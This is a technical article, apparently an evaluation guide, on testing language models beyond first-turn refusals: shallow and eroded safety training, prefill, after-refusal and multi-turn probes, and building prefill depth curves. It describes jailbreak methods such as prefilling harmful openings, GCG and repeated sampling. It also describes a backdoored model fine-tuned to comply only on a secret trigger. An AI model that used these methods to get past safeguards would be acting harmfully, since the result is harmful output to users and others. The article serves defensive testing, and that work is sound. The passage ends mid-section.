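# Testing language models beyond the first refusal to find shallow or eroded safety training

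## What a first-turn refusal test measures

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Testers usually check it with a first-turn refusal test, in which they send one harmful request in a new conversation and record whether the model declines. Well-trained models decline nearly every request in such a test, but some still give harmful answers when someone else has written the first words of the answer, when more text follows a refusal, or when the conversation has gone on for several turns.

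This can happen because the safety training only affected the opening of an answer, or because it was once stronger and has since eroded. A first-turn refusal test often cannot distinguish either weakness from sound training because of how language models produce text.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the whole conversation so far, including whatever it has already written of its own answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. For a request x and an answer made up of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

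P(answer | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so an answer that starts by refusing or complying will probably continue that way.

Developers first train a model on billions of tokens of text to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has no settled habit of refusing requests. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave as people prefer, and safety training is part of this later stage. After that, a customer or hobbyist may fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job. Fine-tuning is cheap, and popular methods adjust less than 1% of the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in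 Capability*). It can also weaken the safety training when nobody intends it to.

### The test, step by step

HEx-PHI, a widely used set of harmful requests, is a good example of a first-turn refusal test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew up 11 categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, including malware, fraud and violations of privacy. They collected 30 requests for each category, 330 in all. Many of the requests came from multi-turn conversations, and the researchers reworded these so that a compliant model would produce the harmful material in its first reply. This makes the set convenient to run, but it also removes the gradual approach of the original conversations.

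The set leaves out three kinds of prohibited use (tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-stakes government decisions) because models at the time mostly complied with such requests anyway. It therefore covers uses that the policies prohibited and that developers had made some effort to prevent.

The model answers each request once, and a judge rates the answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues kept randomness to a minimum, so the model gave roughly its most probable answer. Their judge was another language model, GPT-4, which received the relevant policy, the request, the answer and a scale from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the user asked, against the policy). In their test, the harmful-response rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5. Answers that scored 4 are not counted, even though they contain plainly prohibited content.

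A simpler method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as harmful, which overstates the harmful rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo before any fine-tuning, phrase matching counted 11.2% of answers as harmful, while the judge counted 5.5%. In one of the disputed cases, the user asked for health disinformation and the model wrote an article debunking it. Phrase matching flagged this good answer as harmful because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

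Judges also make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Their judge model, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The choice of requests also affects the result. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. Because a harmful-response rate depends on the request set and the judge as well as the model, two models' rates are comparable only if both were measured with the same requests and the same judge.

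The figure is also not very precise. With 330 requests, one answer changes the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points, and one answer in a category of 30 changes that category's rate by 3.3 points. A model that gives no harmful answers in the test could still have a true harmful-answer rate as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

Recent models score near the top of the scale. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the AI company Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Opus 4.1, gives a harmless-response rate of 98.76% on tests of a single reply to a single query. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls the test saturated. A saturated test can still catch a model that has become much worse, but it can barely distinguish between good ones.

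### Shallow and eroded safety training

Shallow safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so it does little to prevent harmful output after them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and contrasted it with deep safety training, which lets a model recover even from a harmful start. Depth here means the number of answer tokens already in place when the tester starts measuring the model's own behaviour.

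Safety training is eroded when a model has partly lost it, most often through later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can have this effect even when the examples are harmless. After Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat.

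Shallowness concerns where in an answer the safety training acts, and erosion concerns what has happened to the model since that training. A model can have either problem without the other. The table shows what a first-turn refusal test would report in each case. Its figures come from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat and a deepened version they had trained to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

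| Harmful-response rate, first turn | Intact | Eroded |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Near zero (1.5% for the model as released) | Low or high, depending on the loss (3.3% to 23.4% after harmless fine-tuning, 88.9% after fine-tuning on harmful examples) |
| **Deep** | Near zero | Low or high, depending on the loss (0.9% to 3.8% after the same harmless fine-tuning, 55.2% after the same harmful examples) |

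Both intact models should pass a first-turn refusal test. But when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the released model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the deepened model in 2.8%.

Mild erosion is easy to miss. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the released model's rate rose from 1.5% to the 3.3% shown in the table, a difference of about six answers in 330. Fine-tuning the same model on equally harmless chat summaries raised its rate to 23.4%. The deepened model stayed below 4% throughout the harmless fine-tuning. It may have lost almost nothing, or it may have lost something deeper that a first-turn refusal test does not detect.

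A low rate is thus compatible with every cell of the table. A high rate suggests a real problem, but the model may have had little safety training to begin with. A tester who suspects erosion therefore also needs to compare the model with a reference model, the version believed to be intact.

### The inference that fails

The product formula shows why a refusal is not enough to conclude that the safety training is in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves every later factor unchanged. The whole product is then zero, so the model refuses every time. If that first token were already there, however, the model would continue just as it would have before the training.

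Models that refuse plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to attack. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that recent models that were largely robust to such requests became highly susceptible once an answer had been started for them. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) compared three models, and the one least likely to comply with plain requests was also the most susceptible to the attacks tested. Three models are too few to conclude that frequent refusal goes with weakness, but the result shows that testers cannot assume a ranking by refusal rate will hold under attack.

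A test that takes one answer per request also covers only one of the many answers the model could give. When Qi, Panda and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B-Chat repeatedly under varied settings and kept the worst answer to each HEx-PHI request, 54.9% of those answers were harmful.

Someone can deliberately train an unsafe model to pass a first-turn refusal test. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals to plain harmful requests and harmful answers to requests that contained a secret trigger phrase. The model then gave harmful responses to 4.2% of the plain requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger. Tests that go beyond the first refusal might also miss such a trigger.

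The first-turn refusal test is still useful because erosion is often large enough for it to catch. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports HEx-PHI rates above 52% after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, even when the researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate rose steadily with each further pass through the fine-tuning data, slowly for mathematics and code and almost to 100% for harmful examples. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites work in which models held steady for several training steps and then failed quickly. A good score from the steady period is little evidence of how the same model will behave a few steps later.

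### Three probes that look further

As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop's AI assistant has learned never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. In a first-turn refusal test, the tester asks it directly, in the first message, who the culprit is.

- A prefill probe supplies the opening of an answer that gives the ending away, and records whether the assistant still turns back to a refusal.
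- An after-refusal probe lets or makes the assistant begin by declining, and records whether the culprit's name follows all the same.
- A multi-turn probe works towards the ending over several exchanges about the setting, the characters and the plot, and records whether and when the assistant gives it away.

### Who needs them, and with what access

Which of these probes a tester can run depends on their access to the model. A tester with the model's weights (its parameters) can run it on their own machines, make it continue an answer from any point, and read the probability of each token. A tester using a developer's API may or may not be able to prefill, which means placing text at the start of the model's answer. A tester with only chat access can just send messages and read replies.

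A developer checking a new version has the weights, the previous version to use as a reference model, and usually a record of what changed between them. Anthropic reported single-turn and multi-turn results separately for Claude Opus 5 and compared its multi-turn behaviour with that of Opus 4.8. Separate reporting matters because the two results can differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing.

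Companies that host customers' fine-tuned models have a harder job, because they did not choose the training data and may have thousands of models to check. When customers fine-tune through a vendor's interface, the vendor keeps the weights and can run every probe, while the customer can only send requests to an endpoint. A company that hosts fine-tuned versions of openly released models also has the weights, and it can usually download the original for comparison. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models with their originals and found most of them worse overall. The largest average loss was in general capability, and the effects on safety varied a good deal from model to model.

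Anyone who downloads an open-weights model, including an outside evaluator, can prefill its responses freely. A first-turn refusal test alone is therefore an especially weak basis for judging an open release. The evaluator may still lack the model's history, including any stronger version that the developer never published.

Outside testers now have fewer ways to test closed models. Anthropic's developer documentation describes prefill as a request whose last message is already in the model's role, so the response continues directly from it. Models that don't support prefill return an error. These include Claude 4.6 and all later models, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno. On several recent models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new accounts also can no longer edit the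 earlier messages around a record of the model's reasoning in the middle of a conversation. Testers can still run multi-turn probes and read what follows any refusal the model produces on its own. Removing prefill also prevents ordinary users of the interface from using it. But it doesn't deepen the model's safety training, and the developer now has to check how deep that training is.

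## Why safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models they studied had shallow safety training, and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025. They measured where training had changed the models, then altered the training to test their explanation.

### The limiting case

In the extreme case described earlier, a harmful answer has a probability of zero only because its first token does. The same effect occurs with less extreme numbers. Suppose a base model starts to comply with 70% of harmful requests and follows through in 90% of those cases, so that 63% of requests end in a harmful answer. Training that cuts the 70% to 1% and leaves the 90% unchanged lowers the harmful-response rate to 0.9%. If a compliant opening is already in place, however, the rate is still 90%.

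Two measurements help show whether safety training in real models is concentrated in the first few tokens. One is how safe a model becomes just by starting its answer with a refusal, and the other is where in an answer safety training has changed the model's predictions.

### Giving a base model a refusal opening

Safety-trained models use very few phrases to open their refusals. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues took the corresponding base models, placed a refusal opening at the start of each answer and let the models continue.

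| Opening placed in the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

A two-word refusal opening removed about three quarters of the Llama model's harmful answers, and longer openings removed more. This is probably because refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, and a base model has already learned this pattern. Training that only made such an opening likely would therefore achieve most of what is needed to make a model look safe.

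The shortcut would not eliminate harmful answers entirely. With the same openings, the safety-trained versions of both models gave no harmful answers. The gap between 16.4% and zero suggests that their training had some effect beyond the second token. The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but a different measurement is needed to show how much safety training relies on it.

### Where training changes the model's predictions

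Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compare a base model with its safety-trained version at some point in an answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for each possible next token v, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the trained model's probability:

KL(trained ‖ base) = Σ P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) / P_base(v)]

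The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. If only two tokens were possible, and the trained model gave them 90% and 10% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If the base model gave them 50% each, it would be about 0.37.

To measure this along harmful answers, Qi, Panda and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write one for each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They then gave both models a request and the first few tokens of its harmful answer, compared the models' predictions for the next token, and repeated this at each position. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on. As the number of harmful tokens supplied increased, the harmful-response rates of the two safety-trained models also rose quickly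 from near zero to over 50%.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). The divergence began at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens. That is still a noticeable difference on the two-token scale above, so "shallow" here means that training changed later predictions too, but by less.

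### What a few steps of harmful fine-tuning change

If the refusal depends on a few tokens, a small amount of further training on those tokens should be enough to remove it. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each gradient step adjusts the parameters once, based on a batch of examples. With batches of 64, six steps amount to only three or four passes through the examples.

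The size of each adjustment depends on the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, and one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.7. In the harmful answers, the loss was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. The gradients and the resulting changes to the model's predictions were also larger there. The lower loss on later tokens means that once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model already gave fairly high probabilities to the rest of it.

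Part of this pattern would appear without any safety training, because the start of an answer is harder to predict than its continuation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions. A high loss on the opening of a harmful answer is therefore weaker evidence of shallow safety training than it seems. This caveat doesn't apply to the speed of the collapse, from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

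### Training a model to recover

The measurements so far fit the explanation, but an intervention tests it more directly. If the model continues harmful answers because it has had too little safety training at later token positions, training it at those positions should make it continue them less often.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trained their deepened model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. For the bookshop assistant described earlier, the text would start to name the culprit and then decline. The researchers made these examples from 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came first, as in ordinary safety training. Otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with every length equally likely. They also trained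 the model on harmless instructions, with the original model's answers as targets, to preserve its normal behaviour on those. Meta has not published its training process, so they started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of training a model from scratch.

| Harmful tokens already in place | Harmful-response rate, released model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
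| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose on the later tokens of harmful answers. The model's other abilities declined little. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction-following, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points.

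The model had been trained on this kind of interrupted answer, so its success against prefilling is not very surprising. Its results against other attacks are more informative. One of these, GCG, searches for text to append to the request, usually text that makes a compliant opening most likely. Its success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. The success rate of repeated sampling with varied settings fell from 54.9% for the released model to 11.3%. Both attacks depend on getting the model past its opening refusal, so we would expect these improvements if shallow safety training were a common cause of its vulnerability to them. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so it evidently works in other ways too.

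The benefit of the extra safety training evidently depended on the kind of training, not just the amount. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in two ways, training one version to refuse from the start of the answer and the other to refuse after 50 tokens of harmful text. When the answer began with 25 harmful tokens, the first version gave harmful answers in 75.3% of cases and the second in 3.8%.

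The second version recovered less reliably when the harmful text was longer. Its harmful-response rate rose from 3.8% with 25 tokens of harmful text to 20.9% with 100, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar rise after the same training. Lyu's group also found that learning to recover at the start of an answer only partially protected a model when the harmful text came later, after the model had begun to refuse.

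### Holding the first five tokens in place

The other intervention keeps the opening of the answer fixed during fine-tuning. If harmful fine-tuning does its damage by changing the opening, this should prevent most of the damage, even if the rest of the answer can change.

Qi, Panda and colleagues altered the fine-tuning procedure so that it reduces the adjustment for any token on which the model has already moved far from its original behaviour. They multiply each token's gradient by a weight

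w = 2σ(β × [log P_original(token) − log P_current(token)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), P_original comes from the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, P_current comes from the model as it now stands, and β sets how tight the constraint is. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the model makes a token more probable than it originally was, the weight drops and the pressure to go further fades.

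The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. For a token that fine-tuning has made ten times more probable, the weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four, and 0.89 after that. So the constraint nearly stops further change in the probabilities of tokens two to five and barely affects later ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
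|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples that recast the model as a wholly obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Refusals mixed with harmful answers to a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

When the fine-tuning data were harmless, the constraint only slightly reduced performance on the task being taught. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics.

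This is good evidence that the first five tokens largely decide the result of a first-turn refusal test. But all of these rates come from tests in which the model writes its own opening, so the 4.6% shows that the constraint preserved the opening but doesn't measure what happened at later positions, where the model was almost free to learn from the harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface could adopt such a constraint, but it would still need a prefill probe to find out what its customers' models had lost at those later positions. The constraint doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who wants a harmful model can fine-tune without it.

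### Why ordinary training has this effect

The usual training methods do little to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and as Qi, Panda and colleagues point out, nobody naturally writes an answer that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model receives a score for each answer it writes. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

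Other work adds two reasons. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points to the KL penalty that many methods use to preserve a model's abilities by keeping it close to the original. Changing a few early tokens can satisfy the safety objective without moving the model far from the original. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), found that in preference data, where people mark one of two answers as better, the signal that distinguishes the better answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

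Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the RLHF part of this into a theorem. The theorem assumes that each complete answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training lowers the average score while a KL penalty keeps the model near the base model. The expected harm after a token is the average harm score of the finished answer, given what the model has written so far. Young proves that the training signal at a position is the covariance between the expected harm after the token there and the score function, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the training.

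In the bookshop example, an answer is harmful if it reveals the ending. Suppose half the assistant's answers open by declining and stay harmless, while the other half open by agreeing and always go on to name the culprit. The expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. Later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the safety objective gives no training signal there. Young calls the last position that affects expected harm the harm horizon. In less clear-cut cases the signal fades gradually, and when the safety objective is weak relative to the KL penalty, the divergence between the trained model and the base model fades gradually too.

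Young concludes in the abstract that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety training, however well the optimisation works. This is stronger than the proof supports, because the theorem assumes that the opening of an answer settles whether it is harmful. A language model also uses the same parameters at every position, so training that acts on the first token can change predictions at the fiftieth as a side effect. Young's derivation of how recovery training would work treats the parameters of different positions as separate. The whole argument is mathematical, with no experiments.

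The theory does explain why recovery examples work. They place the model in situations it would almost never reach by itself and reward it for turning back. Young models this as a penalty for not producing a token that begins a recovery, such as an apology. In the solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If a base model has a 1% chance of turning back at a given point, adding 5 to the log-odds raises that chance to about 60%.

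Lyu and colleagues offer a different account, which also covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A base model already continues a refusal well once it has started, so the later tokens are easy to predict and training on them changes the model little. Under their assumptions, when the model gives the actual next token at a later position a probability of at least 1 − ε, the gradient of the prediction there is smaller than C × √(2ε), where C is a constant. If that probability is at least 99%, the bound is about 0.14 × C.

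The researchers' own measurements fall well short of 99%. They describe next-token probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, because a refusal can continue in many equivalent wordings. But when ε is 0.5, the bound is C, so the theorem no longer implies that the later gradients are small. The researchers acknowledge that their data support only a softer version of the assumption. It remains plausible that a model learns less from what it can already predict, but how much of the concentration this explains is an open question.

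### Under-trained later positions

Bach and colleagues also attribute shallowness to weak training signals at later positions, and they looked for the tokens that training had neglected. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. With harmful requests and openings designed to get past a refusal, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. With harmless requests, they counted about 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

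These counts are hard to interpret. A base-favoured token is one that training made less likely, so a high count could just as well mean that training changed a lot. Two identical models would have no such tokens. The count also falls at later positions, where one would expect it to rise if it measured how little training had changed the model. The comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 safety-trained model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

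Their next experiment is more convincing. At each step, they ran both the base and safety-trained models and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. This exaggerates the effect of training. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most of its scores on other tests changed by no more than one or two points. So training still seems to make refusal more likely at later positions, but not by enough to change the outcome, which fits under-training better than no training at all.

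They then trained the correction into four models, and tested them with longer prefills.

| Model | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

In the "before" column, the newest of the four models was the most vulnerable. This answers one objection to the original argument, that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and early Gemma models from 2023 and 2024. However, all four models here are small. Whether the same pattern holds in the largest commercial models is unknown, because a KL profile requires the full next-token probabilities of both the base model and the trained one, and outsiders do not have these.

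### What a KL profile can miss

KL divergence measures how much two models differ but doesn't show which is safer. Qi, Panda and colleagues note this about their own recovery-trained model, so they rely on attack results to show that it improved.

A low divergence can also be misleading. Suppose that at each position in a harmful answer, a base model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse, and safety training raises this to 10%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.14. If the chances at each position are independent, the base model will break off within 20 tokens 18% of the time, and the trained model 88% of the time. A model could therefore usually recover even if its divergence curve looks almost flat after the first few tokens, and only a prefill probe would reveal this.

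The choice of text matters too, because some words tend to appear at particular positions. If a model's predictions changed mostly around words that usually come early, the average change by position would peak at the start even if position itself made no difference. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a method for separating the effects of token and position. It subtracts the divergence expected from the positions where each kind of token occurs from the average divergence around that token. The analysis covers the first 512 tokens of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and two safety-trained versions of it.

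The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is similarly cautious about the wider claim that safety training is superficial. It finds the evidence compatible with that claim in selected models and settings, but does not accept that later training only ever changes a model's style, or that the mechanisms behind the model's reasoning always stay the same.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" in a different sense. It calls safety training shallow when a model rejects harmful requests without reasoning about them in any depth, which leaves the model vulnerable to requests that disguise their purpose. A model could have this weakness and still recover well from a harmful opening, so a good result on a prefill probe would not rule it out.

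### Training that moves the change elsewhere

Some newer methods do not concentrate the change at the start of the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports a KL divergence from the original model that stays high throughout responses to safety-related requests and very low on general ones. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust the whole answer at once during generation, guided by a second model that scores answers. They argue that this method can correct a harmful opening afterward because it does not work token by token.

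Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short stretch of text will determine the rest of the answer, and choose where that stretch goes. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B this way with reinforcement learning. In one variant, the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct and a reply followed. The KL divergence between the model before and after training, given the same instructions, was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

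The decision also controls the reply. When the researchers overwrote it, they could make the reply safer or less safe, and forcing a decision to refuse gave a safe reply every time, even before the training. After the training, altering the decision also had less effect on the reply. This safety training acts well beyond the first few tokens, so it is not shallow by the definition used here. It is still concentrated in one stretch of the answer, which may begin dozens of tokens in. A prefill probe on such a model therefore has to record both how many tokens the supplied text contains and whether it stops before or after the decision.

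## Running a prefill probe and reading its depth curve

Repeating a prefill probe with longer and longer openings gives a depth curve, which shows how far into a harmful answer the safety training still has an effect.

### What the probe measures

In an ordinary test, the model chooses its first token from the request alone. In a prefill probe, the tester fixes the first d tokens of the answer, and the model chooses token d + 1 from the request and those tokens together. For a request x and an opening made up of tokens o1 to od, the probe estimates

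R(d) = P(the model refuses within its next w tokens | x, o1, …, od)

averaged over all the requests. The number w is how long the tester waits for a refusal. When d is zero there is no opening, and R(0) is simply the refusal rate of a first-turn refusal test. That test is therefore the first point on the curve.

Some researchers, including Qi, Panda and colleagues, instead plot the harmful-response rate at each depth. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also change the subject, write something harmless or produce gibberish.

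For the bookshop assistant, the tester would write a long answer that gives away the ending, cut it after 5, 25 and 100 tokens, and let the assistant continue from each cut. The first 100 tokens may already name the culprit, in which case the tester records whether the assistant stops there or goes on to explain how he did it.

### Choose the requests

The probe should use requests that any sound model would refuse, because compliance with a borderline request is hard to interpret. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, by Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine of the research institute FAR.AI, mainly uses ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers repeated their measurements on StrongREJECT, whose 313 requests range from disinformation to violent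 crime.

The number of requests limits how small a difference the curve can show. At a true refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 330 requests, 7 with 179 and 14 with 50.

Requests that the model answers even without an opening can't show whether an opening breaks a refusal, but dropping them leaves each model with a different set of requests. In a related experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) filtered their test questions separately for each model, and they warn that their models are not directly comparable as a result. It is simpler to keep every request and report R(0) next to the other points.

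### Obtain the openings

A generic opening only agrees to help, so the tester can use the same one for every request. A request-specific opening also names the topic. Struppek and colleagues tested both kinds on six large recent models. On average, generic openings led to harmful answers for 19.6% of requests, and request-specific openings did so for 47.1%. The most effective of the 23 types of opening they tried averaged 73.7%.

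Short openings like these can test only one small depth. Plotting a whole curve requires long harmful answers to cut from, which safety-trained models rarely write. To get them, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model for *Any-Depth Alignment* until it complied with every request in four standard sets, including HEx-PHI. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers used the first d tokens of each answer as the opening for depth d. All the openings for a request therefore share the same style and line of argument, and differ mainly in length.

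A collection of such answers is itself dangerous, and a tester should guard it as closely as the results. It may not need to contain usable instructions, though. In Zhang and colleagues' examples for Claude, openings of 100 to 200 tokens with only generic or placeholder content were enough.

One opening per request is enough to compare depths, or to compare a model with its reference model. To estimate how badly a model could fail against someone who keeps trying, the tester needs several openings and a rule for combining them. An average over openings describes a typical try. Struppek and colleagues wanted the attacker's view, so they made five versions of each type of opening for every request and reported two rates:

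- The best-opening rate is the result for whichever type did best overall. A type succeeds on a request if any of its five versions does.
- The any-opening rate counts a request as a failure of the model if any of the 115 openings produced a harmful answer.

The any-opening rate is at least as high as the best-opening rate, and usually much higher than the average. If a report gives only "the harmful-response rate under prefill", readers can't tell which of the three it is.

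### Fix the depths

The grid of prefill lengths should start at zero and be densest at the short end, where most models change. Qi, Panda and colleagues used 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues went up to 2,500. A grid of 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 tokens would cover the lengths at which most released models fail and those at which a model trained on recovery examples starts to fail. If the developer used such examples, the grid should extend well past the longest harmful stretch in them.

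This costs little. Eight depths and 330 requests make 2,640 continuations, and at 50 tokens each the model has to write only 132,000 tokens.

Token counts are hard to compare between models because each model family divides text differently. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention, for example, that Claude Haiku 5.5 uses more tokens than Haiku 4.5 for the same text. Twenty-five tokens may therefore contain noticeably less of the harmful answer in one model than in another. When comparing models from different families, it is better to cut the text at the same word and report the depth in both words and tokens.

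### Let the model continue

The main choice is the waiting time w. Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens, which is two or three sentences. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token, independently of the others. It will refuse within 50 tokens about 40% of the time and within 200 tokens about 87% of the time. The same model would therefore look weak with a 50-token wait and fairly robust with a 200-token wait.

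Both numbers are valid. A short wait misses some recoveries, but a refusal that arrives after 200 tokens may come too late to prevent any harm. The tester can avoid choosing w in advance by letting the model write a long continuation, saving it and recording where any refusal starts. The tester can then calculate R(d) for several values of w. Struppek and colleagues let answers to harmful requests run to 4,096 tokens.

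Sampling settings matter too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues kept randomness low in their first-turn refusal test, while Struppek and colleagues used each model's default settings, which are closer to what users get. The tester has to use the same settings at every depth.

### Judge only what the model wrote

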